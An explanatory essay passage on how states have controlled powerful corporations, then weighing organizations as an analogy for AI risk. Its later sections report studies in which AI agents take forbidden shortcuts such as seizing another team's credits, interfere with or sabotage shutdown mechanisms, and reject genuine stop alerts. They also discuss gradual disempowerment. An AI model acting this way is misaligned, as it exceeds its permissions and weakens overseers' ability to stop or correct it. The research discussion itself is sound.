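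Firms manage with incomplete contracts because other institutions fill the gaps. A court can read an unwritten term into a contract if both sides would obviously have agreed to it. Company law adds duties of loyalty and good faith that a charter doesn't have to spell out. Custom and reputation fill many of these gaps, so a porter will walk around a vase without checking whether his contract requires it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can interpret incomplete contracts as people do, using these outside rules and norms.

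Language models have learned a good deal about such norms from human writing, but the AI consultancies that Shen and colleagues built showed that the models don't apply them reliably.

An agent can also know the rules without accepting them. The lawyers who drafted objects clauses thirty paragraphs long understood the ultra vires rule and used that knowledge to free their clients from it. An AI system that could predict what a court would forbid might use its predictions in the same way, unless it also aimed to keep to the purpose behind its instructions.

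## How states have reined in powerful corporations

A charter restrains a company only if somebody can enforce it, and a very powerful company may be able to resist enforcement. LeCun's argument for containment depends on societies having usually enforced their rules anyway. There are clear successes, but some took decades, and after others, corporations soon regained much of their power.

### The company that ruled India

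Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading business with posts on the Indian coast. Its army then won battles at Plassey in 1757 and Buxar in 1764, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won it more land to tax. Its three armies were sometimes twice the size of the British Army, and at their largest had about 260,000 men, mostly Indians under British officers.

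The British government first responded to the East India Company's control of Bengal's revenue by asking for a share. Under an Act of 1767, listed in FIBIS's *East India Company Acts of Parliament*, it recognized that control in return for £400,000 a year. A famine then killed perhaps millions of people in Bengal while the Company went on collecting land tax. Its employees came home with huge fortunes, and some bought seats in Parliament.

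Ministers took control only when the East India Company ran out of money in 1772. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*, the Company got a loan the next year in return for accepting that the British state had ultimate authority over its territory. Parliament also put a governor-general and a council of four in charge there. Three of the councillors, newly arrived from London, spent nearly two years outvoting the governor-general, Warren Hastings.

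In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed a bill to give the East India Company's powers to commissioners, most of them his allies. Opponents feared that his party would use the Company's many well-paid jobs to keep itself in office. George III had the House of Lords defeat the bill, then dismissed the government. In 1784 the new prime minister, William Pitt, got an Act through Parliament that let the directors continue to appoint people to most of the jobs but allowed a Board of Control, made up of six government appointees, to direct the Company's policy. Parliament then renewed the Company's charter for twenty years at a time and kept taking privileges away.

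| Act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Its claim to be the highest authority in its territory | Army, taxes, trade monopoly |
| 1784 | The final say on policy in India | Trade monopoly and most appointments |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopoly of trade with China |
| 1833 | All its trade | The administration of India, and its armies |
| 1858 | Its territory and armies | Dividends for its shareholders |

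Merchants and manufacturers in cities such as Liverpool and Glasgow campaigned against the East India Company's monopoly because they wanted to trade with Asia themselves. In 1833 Parliament also bought off the company's shareholders by guaranteeing them a dividend of 10.5% a year out of Indian taxes.

Parliament was much less successful at stopping conquest. The 1784 Act declared wars of expansion contrary to "the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". But a letter could take half a year to reach Calcutta, so London might not hear of a war until it was nearly over. Marquess Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, conquered so much at such expense that he was recalled in 1805, though Britain kept most of the land. By 1856, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*, the Company or its local allies ruled the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas.

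In 1857 many of the East India Company's Indian soldiers rebelled, and its army put down the revolt with great brutality. The Crown took over the Company's territory and armies in 1858, 85 years after Parliament first asserted authority over it. The Company's directors protested but did not fight. The most serious resistance came from some of its European soldiers, who objected to changing employers without a new enlistment bonus, and the government let about 10,000 of them go home. Parliament dissolved the Company in 1874.

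The British state reined in the East India Company, but the Company's power over India passed to the Crown, which kept it until 1947.

### Break-ups and what grew back

Governments have reduced some companies' power by breaking them up. By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90% of American oil. It alarmed farmers, rivals and politicians by getting secret discounts from railways and buying up competitors. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave Rockefeller's trust, but the owners later moved control of the business to a holding company in New Jersey. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to split the business into 34 companies.

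Standard's shareholders received shares in all of the new companies, so Rockefeller still owned about a quarter of each and became richer as their share prices rose. New oilfields in Texas had helped rivals such as Gulf and Texaco to grow, and Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about two thirds before the court broke it up, so it is hard to say how much the break-up added to the effect of competition. Two of the largest pieces merged in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

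AT&T owned about 80% of America's telephones, most of the long-distance network and the factories that supplied them. The Justice Department sued in 1974, mainly because AT&T made it hard for new long-distance companies to connect to its local lines. AT&T settled in 1982 and gave up its local companies in 1984, which left seven regional firms and an AT&T that had to compete for long-distance calls. One of the seven later bought three of the others and AT&T itself, and took the AT&T name. It did not regain the old monopoly, because by then customers could also call by mobile phone or through a cable company.

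After the Second World War, American officials broke up the zaibatsu, Japan's family-controlled business groups, which they thought had supported Japanese militarism. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, held about a quarter of the capital of Japanese companies when the war ended. Backed by an occupying army, the officials dissolved the holding companies, made the families exchange their shares for bonds that inflation soon made almost worthless, and barred many executives from their posts.

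The Americans also listed 325 companies for possible break-up, but broke up fewer than twenty, because by 1948 Washington wanted a prosperous Japan as an ally against communism. The groups' banks stayed intact, and after the occupation ended in 1952, managers who had worked together for years began to do so again. Companies from the old groups bought shares in one another, and their presidents began to meet regularly. These looser groups, known as keiretsu, influenced their members but had no family at the top giving orders, because the occupation had permanently removed the families.

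### Ant and Alibaba

China's government moved even faster against Ant Group, the company behind the payment app Alipay. Ant had 711 million monthly users in 2020 and arranged loans for many of them, while banks and other partners supplied much of the money and took the risk. Gulf News' *Is Jack Ma back?* reports that Jack Ma, who controlled Ant and had co-founded the online retailer Alibaba, accused Chinese banks that October of having a "pawnshop" mentality. Ten days later, two days before trading was due to start, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale of about $37 billion, which would have been the largest in history.

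Chinese regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its dominance over merchants. In January 2023 Ant Group changed its voting arrangements, which cut Jack Ma's share of the votes from over half to about 6%. That July the authorities fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan. The securities regulator said that most of the problems had been fixed and that it would return to ordinary supervision (Hong Kong Free Press, *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion*, 2023).

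Both companies are still large. Ma sits on the committee of a partnership that can nominate most of Alibaba's board, and in August 2026 he reportedly bought over HK$600 million of Alibaba shares. But regulators have restricted Ant's lending, and a 2023 share buyback valued the company at about $79 billion, down from $280 billion at the time of the failed sale, according to The Business Times' *Jack Ma-backed Ant's profit fell 79% on AI, health care costs*.

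The officials had a sound financial reason to act, since a lender that risks little of its own money has less reason to refuse bad borrowers. The timing suggests that Ma's public criticism also mattered. No independent court could make the officials explain their reasons, which is partly why they could act so quickly.

### Google and Meta in court

American cases against technology companies have taken much longer. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and in August 2024 a judge ruled that it had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. The department asked the judge to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 the judge refused, but banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share search data with competitors.

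The order took effect in February 2026, but in May Google had yet to share any data because a technical committee had not settled the terms (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Google could also still pay Apple for a place on the iPhone. Koenig (2026) reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that at the end of October the judge was worried about how long the process was taking. Google's appeal is due for argument in January 2027.

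In a second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google also had an illegal monopoly in the systems that sell advertising space on websites, but in September 2026 she declined to make it sell its advertising exchange. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that she found the link between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly too weak to justify a sale. Google must instead stop tying the exchange to its other main product for publishers, let rival systems receive the exchange's bids, and accept a monitor for six years rather than the fifteen the government had requested.

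Timing also counted against a break-up. According to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*, Brinkema said during the trial that the market was changing too fast for anyone to predict it several years ahead, and that appeals would probably delay any sale. Rules about conduct could start to work within a year.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) presents the result as a victory. Montoya's *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026) argues that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. The government's own expert estimated that ending one set of pricing rules would cut the fee on Google's ad exchange from 20% to about 16.6%. That would be a real gain for publishers, but Google would still own the exchange.

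The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lost its case against Meta outright. It had reviewed Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 and let both go ahead, but in 2020 it sued to reverse them. In November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta had no monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed, arguing that the judge should have considered whether Meta had a monopoly when the suit began (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). The D.C. Circuit is due to hear both this appeal and the Google case in January (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

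If the judge is right, rivals weakened Meta's position before the government could, but if the FTC is right, a company can buy its competitors, profit for years and keep them because the case against it took so long.

### United Fruit and weaker governments

Some companies have been more powerful than the governments that tried to control them. In the early 1950s the American banana company United Fruit was Guatemala's largest landowner, and it controlled the country's main railway and main Atlantic port. In 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz signed a law to redistribute uncultivated land on large estates. His government offered United Fruit about $630,000 in bonds for one big block of its land, which was the value the company had declared for tax. The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

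In June 1954 a small force that the CIA had armed and trained invaded Guatemala. The army abandoned Árbenz, he resigned, and the next government returned the land. Historians disagree about how much of this United Fruit was responsible for. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit* (1982), emphasized the company's lobbying and Washington connections. Piero Gleijeses argued in *Shattered Hope* (1991) that American fear of communism would have led to the coup anyway.

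Within a week of Árbenz's resignation, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolizing the banana trade. The company settled in 1958 and agreed to help set up a competitor. United Fruit could defy Guatemala with powerful help, but not the United States. In the 1970s its successor bribed a Honduran official to get an export tax lowered, and American regulators uncovered the payment.

### Regulators who serve the industry

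A state strong enough to control a company may still use its power to help that company. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. The state can keep out new competitors or fix prices, which no firm can do alone. Suppose a rule that keeps out new airlines costs each of 40 million passengers $5 a year. No passenger loses enough to hire a lobbyist, but if ten airlines split the $200 million equally, each gains $20 million a year and can hire several.

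Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, American states tended to allow heavier truckloads where farmers owned many trucks, and to set tighter limits where railways made shorter journeys and so faced a greater threat from trucks. In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann reported that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them.

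Airlines are also a good counterexample to Stigler's theory. In 1978 Congress opened the industry to competition, although most large airlines had opposed the change. Alfred Kahn, the chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board, had pressed for it, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Trucking companies and their drivers' union lost a similar fight in 1980. Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, had already revised the theory in 1976 to say that politicians also try to satisfy consumers, because consumers vote. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that scholars often diagnose capture without showing that an industry moved policy away from the public interest. Capture seems to be a common danger, but politicians can sometimes reverse it.

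### What made control possible

| Case | Could the state overpower it? | Did it need special rights from the state? | Did it have strong rivals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company in Britain | Yes | Yes | Only late | Slow takeover |
| Standard Oil | Yes | Few | Yes | Break-up |
| AT&T | Yes | Yes | Small ones | Break-up |
| Zaibatsu under occupation | Yes | Few | Yes | Families removed |
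| Ant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder lost control |
| United Fruit in Guatemala | Not with Washington against it | Yes | No | Control failed |

Every state that succeeded had superior force, which Guatemala's government lacked. Superior force was not always enough, since the United States could easily overpower Google and has still struggled to change it through the courts. A corporation's dependence on state-granted rights helps a government only if that government can withstand the consequences of withdrawing them. United Fruit relied on Guatemalan concessions, but it could turn to a stronger state when the government threatened its land.

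Rivals helped states rein in powerful corporations. They took customers from Standard Oil, lobbied against the East India Company's monopoly, and made it safer to weaken a dominant firm because they could supply its customers. AT&T's break-up shows that strong rivals need not exist beforehand, although it worked partly because some rivals were ready to expand.

States also had time to make mistakes and correct them. The arrangements of 1773 worked badly, but Parliament still had the power to replace them, and did so eleven years later. Parliament had acted too late, however, for the people in Bengal who had already starved.

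Replacing the people in charge was another way to control corporations. Officials in London recalled Wellesley, and the occupation authorities removed zaibatsu executives. This also worked on captured regulators, as when President Carter put Kahn in charge of the board that had protected the airlines.

States are also organizations that seek power. Britain took India from the East India Company for itself, the American occupation stopped breaking up Japanese companies when it wanted an ally, and China's leaders silenced a critic while regulating a lender. When a state reins in a company, only the company may lose power.

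As with organizations that limit themselves, the famous cases may not be typical. Regulators make thousands of ordinary firms obey the law every year, but few books cover this, and companies that influence the rules early enough may never face a case. A comparison of companies that governed territory is a little less selective. The Dutch East India Company, the Hudson's Bay Company, the Royal Niger Company and the British South Africa Company all eventually lost that power to a state, between the 1790s and the 1920s. The three British companies received compensation.

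## Whether organizations are a better analogy for AI than individual humans

States have often been slow to control powerful companies, but no company has taken over the world or wiped out humanity. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, used this record to question a common argument that advanced AI probably will do so. An x-risk, or existential risk, is a risk of human extinction or another permanent loss on that scale.

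### The argument with corporations in place of AI

Grace sets out the argument for catastrophe in three steps, then replaces "AI" with "corporation" and changes little else:

1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If goal-directed corporations with superhuman abilities exist, the outcomes they aim for will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe.
3. If most goal-directed corporations have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they could take control of it from humans.

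Each step of the argument has some support. Corporations are under pressure to pursue goals because doing so makes money. We don't know how to give a corporation exactly the goals we want, and instrumental convergence suggests that most other goals would give it a reason to control everything. A corporation that only maximized revenue might be useful for years, until it had enough influence to pursue revenue at society's expense. A large corporation also has far more intelligence than any one person, so it should gradually gain more power than people have.

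Grace expects readers to reject this conclusion. Corporations do seek power and their goals do differ from ours, but people have mostly kept the resulting problems manageable. If the reasoning fails for corporations, it isn't enough for AI either. A defender could answer that corporations are safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough. Grace replies that the argument about AI should include these differences, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

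### What the replies concede

The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein argued in 2022 that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It employs only a small part of humanity, its employees only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is difficult. By contrast, they argued, AI developers will keep building more capable systems until one could overpower everybody. They conceded that economic competition might eventually lead to very bad outcomes even without AI, but they expected AI to advance much faster than that.

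A calculation shows how slowly extra people can improve a decision. Suppose a firm asks each employee for a plan and always picks the best one, and the quality of the plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The best of ten plans will then average about 123, the best of a hundred 138 and the best of a thousand 149. A single adviser whose plans averaged 150 would do slightly better than the thousand employees. Real firms do worse, because their directors don't always recognize the best plan.

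In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that corporations far outperform individuals when many people can divide the work, but gain little when the work needs a single mind. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Yudkowsky thinks business strategy is more like a board game than aircraft design, and that corporations are often worse at it than their cleverest employee. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

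Yudkowsky expects a highly advanced AI to escape these limits. It could think much faster than people, improve its own algorithms and run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. It might also get far ahead of every rival, whereas a corporation always faces other corporations, governments and trading partners of similar intelligence. He concedes that corporations sometimes act as if they wanted to survive and sometimes harm outsiders as if they had no conscience. But he thinks it is a mistake to infer that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than a corporation, or that corporations are the real danger.

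Other readers objected that Grace had chosen the wrong organizations. They argued that the most powerful AI systems should be compared with the most powerful organizations, and that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and nearly used them by mistake, and some have killed millions of their own citizens. Companies might have built nuclear arsenals too if governments had let them. These readers accept Grace's method, but their examples make the record less reassuring. The record is still ambiguous, because no government has ever ruled everyone and even the largest empires have ended.

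These replies partly meet Grace's demand by naming differences that would make the argument apply to AI but not to corporations, such as speed, exact copying and abilities that keep improving. Software can already be much faster than people and easy to copy, but a decisive lead over humanity is a forecast. If the argument relies on that lead, it needs more than bad goals to work. Someone who expects many AI systems of similar ability to keep one another in check could accept the argument's claims about goals and still reject its conclusion.

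### A comparison by feature

| Feature | Individual human | Organization | AI agent | Closer to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of motives | Evolution and upbringing | Founders, owners, rules and members | Training, human writing and instructions | Organization |
| Human components | One person | Many people | None, though people build and run it | Neither |
| Unity of purpose | Fairly high | Often low | High in one agent, lower in some teams | Depends on the system |
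| Speed | Seconds to days | Days to years for large decisions | Often much faster than people | Neither |
| Copying | Impossible | Slow and inexact | Fast and exact | Organization, loosely |
| Lifespan | Decades | Months to centuries | No natural limit | Organization |
| Openness to inspection | Words and conduct | Files, accounts and witnesses | Full records that are hard to interpret | Organization, loosely |
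| Dependence on human cooperation | High | Complete | High today, perhaps lower later | Both, for now |
| Legal control | Prison and fines | Fines, new directors, dissolution | Acts on its developer or user | Organization, loosely |

AI systems resemble organizations most in where their motives come from. Nobody designs a baby's hunger or its later wish for status, but people do decide what a sales department or an AI system gets rewarded for, and in both cases the result may differ from what they intended. The likeness isn't perfect, because language models learn from human writing and could pick up human ambitions from it, although organizations also pick up ambitions from their members.

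A single AI agent may be more like a person than an organization in having a unified purpose. Unlike a furniture company, it doesn't have to satisfy a finance director and a sales department with different aims. Teams of agents can lose this unity. This happened in the AI consultancies that Shen and colleagues built, where some agents ignored the others' objections.

Engineers can inspect every number inside an AI model and rerun its work, whereas investigators can't rerun a board meeting. But a company's memos are in ordinary language, which is still easier to understand than a model's numbers. Many AI agents also write out their reasoning, much like a memo, but it may not accurately describe what caused their actions.

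A court can fine a company or remove its directors, but an AI agent has no money to lose and no fear of prison, so legal penalties have to target its developer or user. LeCun is right that engineers can change a machine more directly than a court can change a company, but this holds only while the developer controls every copy of the machine.

Organizations share more features with AI than individual humans do, which fits List's view of group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence. But counting shared features is a poor way to choose an analogy, because a single feature can matter more than the rest. The most important feature is the source of motives when asking whether AI could seek power without evolved drives, and dependence on people when asking whether anyone could contain it.

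### Whether power-seeking can arise without evolved drives

Studying individual humans can't show whether agents without evolved drives would seek power, because all humans have these drives. Organizations are better evidence, although their members have these drives too. AI agents now provide a more direct test than either.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten AI models seven kinds of office work in a simulated computer system. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke a rule. For example, a model could take another team's computing credits to keep a service running, or interfere with controls that would shut down the machine it was working on. Nobody told the models to use the shortcut. The researchers then changed one condition at a time.

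| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 2% |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 2% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 18% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Under 1% |

Across all conditions, the agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In one task, the official procedure left a service 500 credits short. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

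The agents' response to a blocked procedure is evidence that they were trying to complete their tasks, just as Transamerica's workaround for the ban on interstate branches was evidence that it was trying to expand. The agents also took far fewer shortcuts when shortcuts served no purpose, even if they had permission to take them. We would expect both results from instrumental reasoning, even without a desire for rank.

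It is harder to say whether this counts as seeking power. Credits and a running machine are useful for many goals, but an agent that takes just enough to finish one job is more like an employee who takes money from another department's budget than like a would-be ruler. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent plans against the users' interests and warn that their results don't confirm instrumental convergence.

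Earlier tests produced more dramatic results that were harder to interpret. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that AI models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism that interrupted them during simple maths problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that ambiguous instructions explained much of this behaviour. In other tests, researchers asked a model to imagine itself in a dramatic situation, so it might have acted badly because that seemed to fit the story. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by using ordinary tasks and clear rules. They found only 11 transcripts in which a model clearly suspected it was being tested, though a model might suspect this without writing it down.

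There is therefore a fairly good case that an agent without evolved drives can seek resources or evade controls as a means to an assigned goal. To show that it would do so without having learned from human writing, researchers would need to test an agent trained on other data.

### How strong it would be

Comparing AI to individual humans could make it look either tame or dangerous, depending on whether one thinks of a contented gardener or a dictator. Organizations vary just as much. Some try to buy every rival, and others shut down on a date they set themselves. Measurements of AI agents are a better guide than either comparison, and the rates of power-seeking measured so far have mostly been low.

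*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them 2,800 tasks in all. An AI judge looked for agents that gained access or resources beyond what the task needed, hid what they were doing, or tried to avoid termination. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rate for each model ranged from zero to 5.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it kept starting jobs that nobody had assigned yet. The researchers thought this was often confusion rather than strategy.

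Some of the agents were told they would be terminated if they failed too many tests. The threat did not raise the average rate of power-seeking, but it changed one model's behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 often went back to repair earlier work to keep its score above the limit, and openly gave that as its reason.

Azarm and colleagues also sent the agents security alerts telling them to abandon their task. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40%, even though the alerts contained the correct code. The models usually explained that the message might be a forgery. The researchers didn't count this as power-seeking, and a careful employee might also question an unexpected order. But someone who urgently needed to stop an agent would have the same problem whatever the agent's reason.

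Training can make such tendencies stronger or weaker. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, put the same 76 prompts to sixteen successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. They counted answers in which the model reasoned in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or copying itself. The share of these answers rose from 25% to 38% over a stage of training that taught the model to prefer some answers to others. The developers then rewarded the model for results that a program could check, such as correct solutions to maths problems. The share rose to 46% early in this stage, then fell to 12% by the end.

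The share of answers showing instrumental reasoning did not keep rising, which suggests that more training towards a goal does not always produce more of it. But Alparslan and colleagues measured what the model wrote, not what it would do with real tools. Their two AI judges agreed on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% when the share was highest.

Organizations may make power-seeking look milder than it would be in AI agents, for a reason Yudkowsky mentions. Executives can be lazy even when competitors threaten the company, and they may turn down a profitable crime because they could go to prison. An AI agent need not be lazy or fear for itself. On the other hand, developers can select AI systems for docility, as breeders do with dogs, more directly than shareholders can select docile executives.

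A model's scale also makes a low rate of misconduct more serious. While an employee who breaks a serious rule in 1% of tasks is a problem for one manager, a model with the same rate that handles a million tasks a day will cause 10,000 incidents daily. Most might be as trivial as borrowing a few credits, but some could be much worse. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company while carrying out a task.

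### What people inside an organization can refuse to do

Organizations are the more useful analogy for containment, because states have designed audits, competition law and ownership rules for agents richer and longer-lived than any person. But those methods work partly because an organization can act only through people, who can refuse, leak information, quit or demand to be paid.

In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted troops to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. Members of the elite Alpha unit refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within days. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of its documents. The documents, which newspapers reported on in 1994, showed how much the company had known about nicotine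 addiction. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a military AI contract, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract.

People often go along with orders instead. In July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion in occupied Poland offered to excuse his older men from shooting Jewish civilians. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at first. Volkswagen sold millions of cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and outside researchers, not its own engineers, uncovered the cheating. An organization's human members can also defeat the people who are supposed to control it, as OpenAI's employees did when they pressed for Altman's return after the board fired him.

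One employee is enough to expose a company's crime. Suppose 5,000 employees know about a crime, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them will do so is over 99%. If the company replaced them with 5,000 copies of an AI agent that had the same 0.1% chance and all behaved alike, the chance of exposure would fall to 0.1%. Real copies don't behave identically, because they work on different tasks and their answers vary, but they are likely to be much more alike than 5,000 people. Developers could train them all to report crimes, which would make exposure far more reliable than it is now, unless the company's leaders could train them not to.

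### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what would happen to firms and states if AI took over most human work. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people in order to function. Wages make up around 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on wages, makes up around 70%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders.

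AI could weaken these ties without any single system trying to seize power. A firm replaces workers because its rivals have done so, and the workers then have less money and less bargaining power. A state that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and if its police are automated, no officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Companies can use their new wealth to influence politicians, so one institution's drift away from human interests can speed up another's.

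If this is right, organizations are part of the danger as well as an analogy for it. Firms and agencies that seek growth and survival today have to keep enough people willing to work for them. Once they no longer needed those people, they could pursue the same ends with fewer limits, even if every AI system they used was perfectly obedient.

The closest historical evidence comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from resources such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens often have less say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found in 2011 that oil wealth did not generally make them less democratic. Rentier states also still rely on human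 soldiers and officials, so they are a mild version of what the theory describes.

Critics disagree about how likely this future is and whether it would be bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that it is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to AI that shares our aims could be an improvement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and that firms and states would still need people if progress stalled.

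A comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that AI systems that accept correction from people would solve the problem, but that depends on which people can correct them. A system that accepts correction only from a ministry's leaders would help the ministry, whatever citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from human control.

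In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that critics keep passing the problem from one institution to another. When he says that workers may lose their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When he says that the state may stop needing its citizens, they answer that culture and democratic institutions will protect them. Each answer can be true only if the institution it relies on still needs people or has some other reason to serve them.

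*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks why society couldn't deal with these problems as they appear. Parliament did that with the East India Company, but Parliament still controlled the Company's charter and had a state stronger than the Company behind it. People could reverse their loss of influence over AI-run institutions only if they noticed it while they still had something those institutions needed.
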